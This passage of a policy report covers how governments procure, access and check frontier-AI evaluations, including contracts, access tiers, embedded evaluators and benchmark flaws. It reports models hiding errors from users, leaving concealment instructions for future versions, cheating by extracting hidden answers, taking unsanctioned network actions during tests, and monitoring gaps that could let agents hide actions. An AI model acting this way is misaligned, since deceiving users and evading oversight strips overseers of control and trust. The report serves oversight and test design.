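SecureBio will fit finished tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write custom tests for threats that existing ones miss. The Commission wants both kinds. It can start using the finished tests sooner, and can compare a model's scores on them with those of models that others have already tested. The custom tests take longer to prepare, but developers have had no chance to train on them.

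The consulting firm Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose models, so it knows the rules its tests are meant to support. FAR.AI does the red teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. METR's contract with the AI Office covers loss of control, the subject of the third lot.

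Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis gave the value of its contract when it announced the award, but the total allows a rough estimate. If all six lots run for three years and receive equal shares, each gets

€9.08 million / (6 × 3) ≈ €504,000 a year

With the July figure of €9.33 million, the average is about €518,000. The real shares probably differ, because the lots involve different amounts of work.

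If a specialist costs €150,000 a year with overheads, half a million euros a year pays for three people and leaves about €50,000 for everything else, including computing. Three good people can hold the workshops, adapt public tests, write a few hundred questions and keep them up to date. But six organisations share the first lot, and an equal split of the yearly average would give each one about €84,000.

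The budget looks much too small for the most informative tests. A laboratory trial as long as the one by Hong and colleagues needs up to 24,000 hours of participants' time. At €20 an hour, that alone would cost about €480,000, nearly all of an average lot's annual budget. The Commission lists uplift studies among the services it can order on demand, but at these prices it could not order many. It would have to choose one or two threats for which a trial might change a decision, or find extra money.

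The tender was also slow compared with the pace of AI development. The Commission published the call on 10 July 2025 and took bids until 25 August, and Technopolis held its first meeting with the AI Office in January 2026. That left about seven months before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. This is enough time to adapt existing tests, but very little to build a new one, measure a human baseline and correct mistakes.

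### The American agreement with Scale AI

The partnership between the American centre and Scale AI, announced in February 2025, is a cooperative research and development agreement. American law allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but not to pay the private partner. This suits a centre with little money, but the company has to expect some other return.

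Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the idea came from the company's dealings with the newly created centre. Scale had the skills and staff to build good tests, while the government knew more about the risks and could bring the right experts together. Fenkell called the result a possible blueprint. He said Scale could easily build more such tests in any field the government cares about, work that would bring the company business as well as serve the public.

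The first test, DualChem, came out in October 2026, 20 months after the announcement. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 32-fold in that time. Scale may have spent only part of the 20 months building the test, but an official who needs a test before the next model release can't count on a first joint project to finish quickly.

According to Fenkell, the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division is sensible, but Scale tested the models itself and reported how they did. The right to run DualChem is more useful to the centre than the first set of scores, because it lets the centre check Scale's results and test a model before release without telling Scale. Otherwise the centre has to wait for Scale and accept its report.

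The centre has also used other routes. SecureBio says its award from the centre, which came before the European contract, was its first major government contract for biological tests. In July 2026 the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduced the AI Technology Evaluation platform. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, says it provides exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. A government platform could also hold tests that outside suppliers build, so that officials could run them without sending each new model's results through the supplier.

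### British contracts, funds and free tools

UK AISI buys from outsiders even though it has more technical staff than its European and American counterparts. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), handled the purchases described here. An early contract notice from DSIT (2024) was for biological tests in which the model can use software tools. In August 2024 the ministry invited bids for a year of work on chemistry and biology tests (DSIT, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, 2024). The work was worth £950,000, about twice the annual average for a European lot.

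The largest of these contracts went to the research organisation Rethink Priorities UK in July 2025, for research and tests on hacking and on what AI systems can do autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives its value as £5 million, twice the initial estimate and more than half that of the entire European tender. DSIT received 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms. Quality counted for 70 per cent of the decision and price for 20. Giving quality more weight makes sense when the buyer may not notice a product's faults, but officials still need the skill to judge quality when they compare bids.

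British purchases can be quick because DSIT often uses a dynamic purchasing system, a list of suppliers drawn up in advance. The department holds a short competition among firms on the list or buys directly from one. In one case described by DSIT (2026), bids closed on 5 December 2025 and RAND Europe started work on 5 January. The contract gave RAND £348,959 and six months to develop ways of identifying and monitoring the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure such as energy or transport. In the European tender, the first work began more than four months after bids closed.

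In January 2025 DSIT was considering a framework agreement, which settles the general terms with several suppliers in advance so that later orders take less time. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) estimates its value at £19.5 million over three years. The planned work included studies with human participants, red teaming, and tests of persuasion, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Such an agreement would suit what the Commission calls "on demand" work, because a public body rarely knows a year ahead which model will need closer examination.

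UK AISI has also paid for tests without specifying each one in advance. In October 2024 it hired the firm Smarter Society, under a £2.3 million contract, to run a fund for outside evaluations. The institute wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", according to DSIT (2025). The firm got the contract 12 days after bids closed and had until the end of March 2025. In autumn 2024, the institute also offered bounties for new tests of what AI agents can do.

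A fund or bounty suits a public body that doesn't yet know which tests will work, because the body can sample many ideas at low cost, including ideas from people who would never bid for a government contract. But it then has to sort the good submissions from the bad, and it may end up with tests that use incompatible software and score the same thing in different ways.

UK AISI's free software, Inspect, helps with this. The institute released it in May 2024, and anyone may use and change it. The three main parts of an Inspect test are the problems, the procedure for putting them to the model, and the scoring. An official can change the procedure to give a model more attempts or better tools without changing the problems. If grant holders write their tests for Inspect, the institute's staff can run them on the day they arrive.

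Here the government supplies tools to outside organisations. A small evaluator can use Inspect instead of building its own system for running models, then examine the records with Transect, the institute's newer tool. The institute benefits because every group that uses Inspect can find faults in it and produces tests in a form the institute can use. Other governments can run those tests without buying anything from Britain.

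The Commission may be paying for its own interface because it wants features that Inspect lacks. The sixth lot also covers cloud infrastructure and a testing method, which free software doesn't supply, and a contractor would have to help the Commission when something breaks. The AI Office should still ask for compatibility with Inspect, since an incompatible system would keep it from using tests that other governments and evaluators have already written.

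A regulator needs unpublished questions as well as free software to run a test that developers haven't seen. Publishing Inspect, which is software for running tests, does no harm, but questions published with it become available for training. A public body can therefore share its software with everyone and keep its most important questions secret.

### Terms to settle in the contract

Secrecy is the easiest contract term to leave vague. The Commission's notice requires new tests to be private to the Commission, but the people who build them will also see them, and in the first lot those people could come from six organisations. Some suppliers also work for AI companies. A contract with Scale AI for a held-out test, for example, should keep the questions from staff who prepare training data for developers. It should also forbid the supplier to run the test on a developer's servers without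 permission, because each run sends the questions to that developer.

Suppliers also need adequate computer security. DSIT's planned framework would have required them to hold Cyber Essentials certification and protect material that the government marks as sensitive. Cyber Essentials covers only the most common internet threats, so on its own it would be a weak defence against a foreign intelligence service trying to steal the test questions.

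If a test is completely secret, outside scientists can't find mistakes in its questions, and another government may pay for a test that already exists. The contract can reduce both problems by letting the buyer publish the method with a few sample questions and share the full test with other public institutes that agree to protect it.

The buyer also needs the right to rerun and modify the test. Testers had to change the instructions to find out how much GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour depended on their being unclear. A buyer who received only a report would have had one figure and no way to find its cause. To make such changes, officials need the questions and answers, scoring rules, software environment, and exact prompts and tools the supplier used.

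A public body doesn't necessarily need to own the test. SecureBio built its virology test before the European contract and others already use it, so buying a licence to run it is reasonable. Insisting on ownership of such a test would raise the price or drive the supplier away. The case for ownership is stronger when the public pays in full for a new test, since the supplier could otherwise sell practice runs to the companies the test is meant to check. In both cases, the public body needs to keep the right to run and change the test after the contract ends, or it will lose the test whenever it changes supplier.

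Updates are harder to price because nobody knows when a test will become too easy. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double nine times during a three-year contract, so tasks that are hard for the best models at the start will be trivial for their successors long before the contract ends. The British chemistry and biology contract had a 12-month term, which could be extended by six months if both sides agreed. This lets either side leave after a year, but if the supplier declines to extend, the institute can be left with an ageing test.

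A contract could instead require the supplier to write harder questions once models do well on the existing ones. If any model scored above 80 per cent, for example, the supplier would have to deliver the new questions within two months, at a price agreed at the start. Bidders will charge more for this, since they may have to keep specialists available. The buyer should probably pay extra only for the few tests it would base a decision on, and let the others expire.

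Finally, the contract should require the supplier to hand over its methods as well as the finished test. DSIT's *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research* is a useful model. It requires the supplier to justify why each set of questions is a robust test of the capability, advise on the technical use of the tests, and give feedback on other tests that the department produces. The last requirement is the most unusual, because the department is paying an outsider to help government's own test builders improve.

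The British chemistry and biology tender included help with calibrating automated graders, programs that mark a model's written answers. Calibration means comparing a grader's marks with experts' marks and correcting the differences. Staff who receive a grader without the experts' marks can't tell whether it still works when a new model writes in a different style. The supplier should therefore hand over those marks, along with the records of its human baselines and the tasks it tried and rejected.

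A public body can also buy a separate review of its own methods. SaferAI received about £64,000 to review how UK AISI assesses risk, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition. It cost less than 2 per cent of the value of the Rethink Priorities contract, so even a small office can afford a review of this size.

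The AI Office will need a thorough handover, since it expects to do some of this work itself. In a July 2026 job notice, the EU AI Office (2026) describes its team as designing the tools, methods and evaluation framework used to enforce the AI Act. The reporting templates in the tender will help new staff, but staff won't learn from them how to get the best performance out of a model. The Office could hold back part of the supplier's fee until officials have run the test on a new model without help and matched the supplier's scores.

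## Getting access to the models and testing them safely

A public body that has bought a test and the right to rerun it still needs access to a model. Anyone can open an account and test a released product, but officials and their suppliers get further access only if the developer agrees or a law lets them demand it.

The European code of practice for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed describing access by separating three things that a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time.

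### What a tester can learn at each level

A tester with access only to the public product can find out what customers, including malicious ones, can get from it today. Charnock and colleagues point out that this measures the model's own abilities poorly, because safeguards hide them and usage limits prevent the tester from running enough trials. The tester also finds any danger only after the public has the product.

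With black-box access before release, the tester can only send requests and read answers, but the developer can switch off the filters around the model and supply a version that doesn't refuse. The results then show what the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards. If the tester can also read the chain of thought, they can more easily tell whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it declined to try.

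Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. One example is log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each possible next word or fragment of a word. Suppose a model chooses the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70 per cent of the time. A tester who can only repeat the question, and does so ten times, gets an estimate with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14

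or 14 percentage points. Reducing the error to one point would take 2,100 repetitions, whereas a tester with log-probabilities can read off the 70 per cent from a single request. The advantage is much smaller when a model reasons at length before it answers or works through a long task, because there are too many possible paths to add up.

White-box access lets a tester examine a model's internal computations and fine-tune it (train it further). Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model doesn't show when asked, so it helps testers find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless.

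Documents and staff can answer questions that no experiment on the model can. METR (2026) found a small example when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its models, and its summary counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that someone reading only the summary could not have noticed. METR called the error a significant issue and recommended a larger sample.

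| What the tester gets | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What can a customer get from it today? | What could the model do without its safeguards? |
| Black-box access with safeguards off | What could it do for someone who defeated the safeguards? | Is a low score a real limit, or did the model hold back? |
| Grey-box access | How likely is a particular answer, even a rare one? | What could further training bring out? |
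| White-box access | What abilities are hidden, and does the model recognise tests? | How did a behaviour arise? |
| Checkpoints and training records | When did a behaviour appear, and did training reward it? | Does it happen in real work? |
| Records of internal use | What have agents done inside the company? | What did they do where nobody kept a record? |
| Staff interviews | Which records matter, and what do they leave out? | Can the evaluator confirm what the employee said? |

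Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model significantly more capable than earlier ones. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which they suggest for step-changes in capability and for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They believe the levels correspond to three standards in the European code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes.

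The AI Office could use these levels to specify what "appropriate" access means when it makes a request. A developer could dispute how the levels are matched to the code, because the match is the researchers' interpretation. A single level can also obscure differences between kinds of access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's team at OpenAI will see code, data and training records but will only be able to query intermediate versions of models. The team will have a lot of information but fairly shallow access to the models, so officials should ask for each kind of access separately.

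They should also ask for enough time. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week of white-box access is of little use if evaluators spend most of it getting their software to work on an unfamiliar system.

### Protecting the model and the test

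Developers have good reasons to limit access. The log-probabilities that make a test more precise can also help a skilled outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, matches six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, against seven risks. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Someone could steal a model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. An evaluator could also expose material by accident, have its login details stolen or still have access after the work ends.

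The map makes it possible to debate each kind of access separately. A developer's refusal to let evaluators download a model is not, by itself, a reason to withhold its test results from them. But Google supported the project, and the map mainly covers risks to developers' property. It also leaves out testing by government regulators, who would have to judge how severe each risk is in their own offices.

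Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The damage was limited because the key was for models that were already public. A key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would have been far more useful to an attacker.

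Most of the precautions are familiar from other industries. Charnock and colleagues mention accounts that expire on a set date, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them. A developer can also let evaluators analyse a model's internals through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how such remote evaluations could protect both the evaluators and the developer's data.

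Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that outside testing needs "mutual privacy", because the developer wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to hide its held-out questions from the developer. In principle, both could put their material into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither can look into. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools still need to become more efficient for very large computations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at once. For now, a public body mostly has to rely on a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, and it can't easily check that the developer complies.

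### Why testing the final version comes late

Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. METR argued in January 2025 that this is an inadequate way to manage risk because models can be dangerous before the public can use them. A company's staff may work with a model for months before customers do, and during that time a misbehaving agent could damage the company's computers or a thief could steal the model.

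Some problems also begin in training. UA.News reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. A test of the finished model might show that it hides errors, but not when this began or whether training had rewarded it.

Release dates are also a poor guide to when the risk changes. The AI Security Institute has described a schedule based on changes in risk instead. Evaluators would test a model when it beats the previous best scores on general benchmarks, even in the middle of training. They would test it again after release if the developer connected it to new tools, or if outside researchers found a way for users to get better performance from it.

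This would be more expensive than one test per release, and evaluators may learn little about the final version from an early one. It would also require knowledge that outsiders lack. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than any third party could learn, but argues that studying how scheming arises takes different skills, which an outside group can build up once and use at several companies. This only works if many developers give outsiders access, since a group that sees one company's training runs has nothing to compare them with.

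Evaluators could test some unfinished models before 2026. OpenAI, for example, says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The newer arrangements also let evaluators see records of how a model was trained and used, and question the people who did the work. Testing at release remains important for assessing misuse, because release sharply increases the number of people who could misuse a model.

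### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI tried an embedded evaluation in the summer. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its internal agents. They worked on OpenAI's premises, with an escort, on devices that never left the building. Reuters reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

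The autumn agreements gave evaluators larger teams and more rights to publish. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later. The table compares the summer pilot with the two autumn arrangements whose terms are best known.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
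|---|---|---|---|
| Team | One researcher from each | Six | Six |
| Duration | Three weeks | No reported end date | Four months |
| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Material | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and training records, for agreed claims and periods |
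| Staff | Some technical staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI got the full 61 pages | METR's own findings, with no company veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redactions | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | Only narrow categories set in advance; METR can publicly dispute them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

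Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is in the top one. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A regulator should therefore find out which tier an evaluator was in before treating its silence about a problem as evidence that there isn't one.

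The other three assessors at OpenAI have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz quotes terms under which METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, monitoring records and records of the model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment of its monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

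Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings to help debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as a check on the company the way METR's or Apollo's work could be.

The two companies' terms differ most in how they treat conversations with employees. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no record shows it, Apollo can report that the company declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers that the monitor was off.

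If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem with a manager's project is unlikely to use that route. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

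OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an employee can be afraid to speak through an official channel whether or not the industry has a standard. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed the simple remedy of allowing private interviews with developers' staff.

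Both companies worry about revealing secrets. Before the announcements, Reuters reported that they had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic says some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when a question really requires them. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

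That last rule protects Anthropic, but it makes the team's work harder to check, because METR's other experts can't review the evidence. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information that companies regard as crucial property is often also relevant to a model's risks. A contract can't remove this conflict, but it can settle who decides. Anthropic's terms give METR a stronger position than Apollo has at OpenAI, because they limit redactions to categories fixed in advance.

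Team size is another concern. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and have been examined for decades. He told Global Security Mag that six people with an employee's access would spend most of their time keeping up with the flow of documents.

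Krell is right that six people can't audit a whole company, and reports from such a team should list what it didn't examine. But six people can answer a narrow question well, such as whether one training run rewarded deception. The more important flaw in the comparison is that bank examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic chose METR and wrote the terms with it. No law requires the company to keep to those terms.

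### What METR could not publish about Anthropic's pace

METR's November study of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models shows that redactions can have drawbacks. The study is separate from the embedded team's work and began earlier in the year. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR called the access unprecedented.

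METR found that the pace had roughly doubled and illustrated this by writing that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. But readers can't check the scores behind this comparison, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

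METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and its own team had some disagreements. If a regulator expected a dangerous capability to arrive in 24 months at the earlier pace, it would arrive in about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace and in eight months at three times. Anthropic removed some of the findings that would help an official tell which evidence supports each end of the range.

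Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and said the company was still assessing it.

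The roadmap argument is serious, and it would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interest. But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to a given redaction. Both reasons apply to publication, but neither is a good reason to keep the evidence from a public body that could protect it. The obvious compromise is for a regulator to read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions change the conclusions.

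### What reaches a regulator

The private agreements give rights to METR and Apollo, and a regulator normally gets only the same public report as a journalist. The White House accord doesn't change that, because it only commits the companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR, evaluators have much less power than the companies and work without a uniform set of rules.

Regulators still gain something from these arrangements. Apollo Research argues that an independent group can make a developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets, by reviewing sensitive material and reporting only its conclusion. This could save a small public body a lot of work if it has reason to trust the evaluator. Officials can also use disputed redactions to decide where to look.

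The arrangements also produce documents that a regulator with legal powers could request. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies as part of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. OpenAI holds the 61-page account of the summer pilot. An investigator who asks for a particular report knows what should arrive, and may avoid waiting months for the heap of files that a request for "all information about monitoring" could produce.

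A public body without such powers has to negotiate before the evaluator starts work, because the evaluator's agreement with the developer will often forbid it to hand over material later, even if it is willing. If the public body pays for part of an evaluation, it can insist on receiving the unredacted report, a list of the access requests that the developer refused, and permission to question the evaluators privately.

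### Tests that reached real organisations

The most capable models can do damage during a test, as happened to Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked. Hiring a specialist doesn't ensure that a test is contained. Models also reached real organisations in tests that the security company Irregular ran for Meta and Google.

UK AISI, a government laboratory, made a similar mistake when it left the internet connected in a hacking evaluation it had configured itself. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. AISI had an ordinary reason for leaving the connection open, and most runs showed no sign of a problem.

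Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent. If every run carried that risk, a team doing only 30 runs would have had a 92 per cent chance of at least one incident:

1 − (1 − 10/122)³⁰ ≈ 0.92

The real risk varies between models and tasks, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a small public body can't assume that testing less than UK AISI will keep it out of trouble.

Clearer instructions help, but they don't reliably keep a model within bounds. In OpenAI's tests with a simulated internet connection, GPT-6 Astra still went out of bounds in two of 500 runs after the instructions ruled this out more explicitly. At that rate, an exercise of 122 runs would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one breach. Testers should tell the model what is off limits and design the test on the assumption that it may go there anyway.

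The most effective precaution is to disconnect the test environment from the internet. UK AISI's agents needed the connection for tools, but testers can usually provide those from a copy stored inside the environment. If a task really needs an outside service, testers can allow that address and block the rest. Before adding the model, a staff member should try to reach a harmless outside address from inside the environment, because if that works, the model might be able to connect too.

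Testers also need to watch the runs as they happen, with a person on duty who can stop a run without asking permission. Reading the records afterwards can explain an incident but not prevent it. The vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring show the risk of relying on live monitoring alone. METR argued in October that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, companies should treat the tools that record their actions as critical to security. In a test, this means storing the records on a separate system that the agent can't change.

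Full isolation makes a test less realistic. A model without a working internet connection may detect that it is being tested, which makes the result harder to interpret. A simulated internet, such as the one UK AISI later used for Astra, avoids harm to outsiders but contains errors that a capable model can detect. This loss of realism is usually acceptable in a capability test, which measures whether the model can carry out an attack, not whether it would. The loss matters more in a propensity test, though testers can partly compensate by studying records of real work instead of running riskier experiments.

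Responsibility is hard to assign after an incident if several organisations took part in the test. A developer may supply the model, an evaluator the tasks and a third company the computers, and each could assume that another had closed the network connection. The contract should name who configures the network, who checks it, who watches the runs and who must tell an affected organisation, with a deadline in hours. It should also state who pays for any damage. California has sued OpenAI over what its attorney general describes as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack. A small nonprofit that had configured such a test might not survive a similar lawsuit.

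## Checking whether a test result can be trusted

Before relying on an outside result, an official should ask whether the test measured the right step in the threat model, whether the testers brought out the model's best performance, and whether the questions and scoring are correct. The official should then ask whether the model had already seen the questions, how many runs produced the figure, and whether another team could reproduce it. This order saves effort because an official can skip the later checks if the test measured the wrong thing. Officials can't assume that a supplier has already made these checks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, issued for comment as draft guidance in early 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

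### The step that matters

UK AISI has a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack on it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections of the network, so the failure gives an official responsible for power stations little evidence of how well the model would attack industrial systems.

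To catch this problem, the official should ask where in the test the model failed, and whether it first had to get past something irrelevant to the threat. Testers can also start some runs partway through, for example at the point where an intruder already controls the office computers.

Officials can also misread the result of a sound test. In January, a researcher who worked on the time-horizon study wrote for METR (2026) that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in one hour or go wrong after two, so an official who wants to know how long an agent could operate unnoticed needs another test.

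### Effort spent on the model

The computing budget alone can change a test result several-fold. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that the best current models complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimate was roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

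Small token budgets most distort the results that matter most to regulators. Agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. It can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra computing. Over the past year, the trend in hacking horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget.

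The official should therefore ask for scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest one, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A flat curve is more reassuring, but a time limit or a cap on the number of turns can also flatten a curve, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the study behind these findings. Scores on some tests really do level off early. For example, every model reached its best score on a set of medical questions within the usual budget.

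The AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate on its hacking tasks, so large gains are expensive. If a doubling adds five percentage points, adding 20 points takes 16 times the budget. Testers may also lack the time to use a large budget. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

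A test can also make a model seem more capable than it is. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit up to 999 answers to a problem, and in some conditions the testers told them whether each one was right. This is realistic for hacking, since an intruder usually finds out at once whether a login worked. But it would overstate a model's ability to advise on laboratory work, where a mistake may not show for days.

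### Faulty questions and disputed scores

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem, and developers began routinely reporting their scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company's engineers had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six people reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of them.

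In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the automatic checks required details of the solution that the problem didn't specify. One check required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem didn't give. In another 18.8 per cent, the checks tested extra features that the problem didn't mention.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, so it overstates how faulty the whole set is. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and progress may have slowed largely because few solvable problems were left. This kind of fault matters to regulators because a dangerous-capability test that rejects correct answers makes a model look safer than it is.

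OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company then audited that set too, estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken.

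The best model had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If 30 per cent are broken, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 10 per cent of the whole set. Some broken tasks had checks so loose that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the set, more than twice the agents' figure. An audit of failures alone will miss such faults, so an official's reviewers should also examine a random sample of the tasks that the model passed.

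A test's score can be disputed even when its questions are correct. In June 2026, METR ran its software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50 per cent time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
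|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a stolen answer as a success inflates the horizon, because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work. Counting it as a failure may give too low a figure, because the model might have managed the work honestly if it had tried. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

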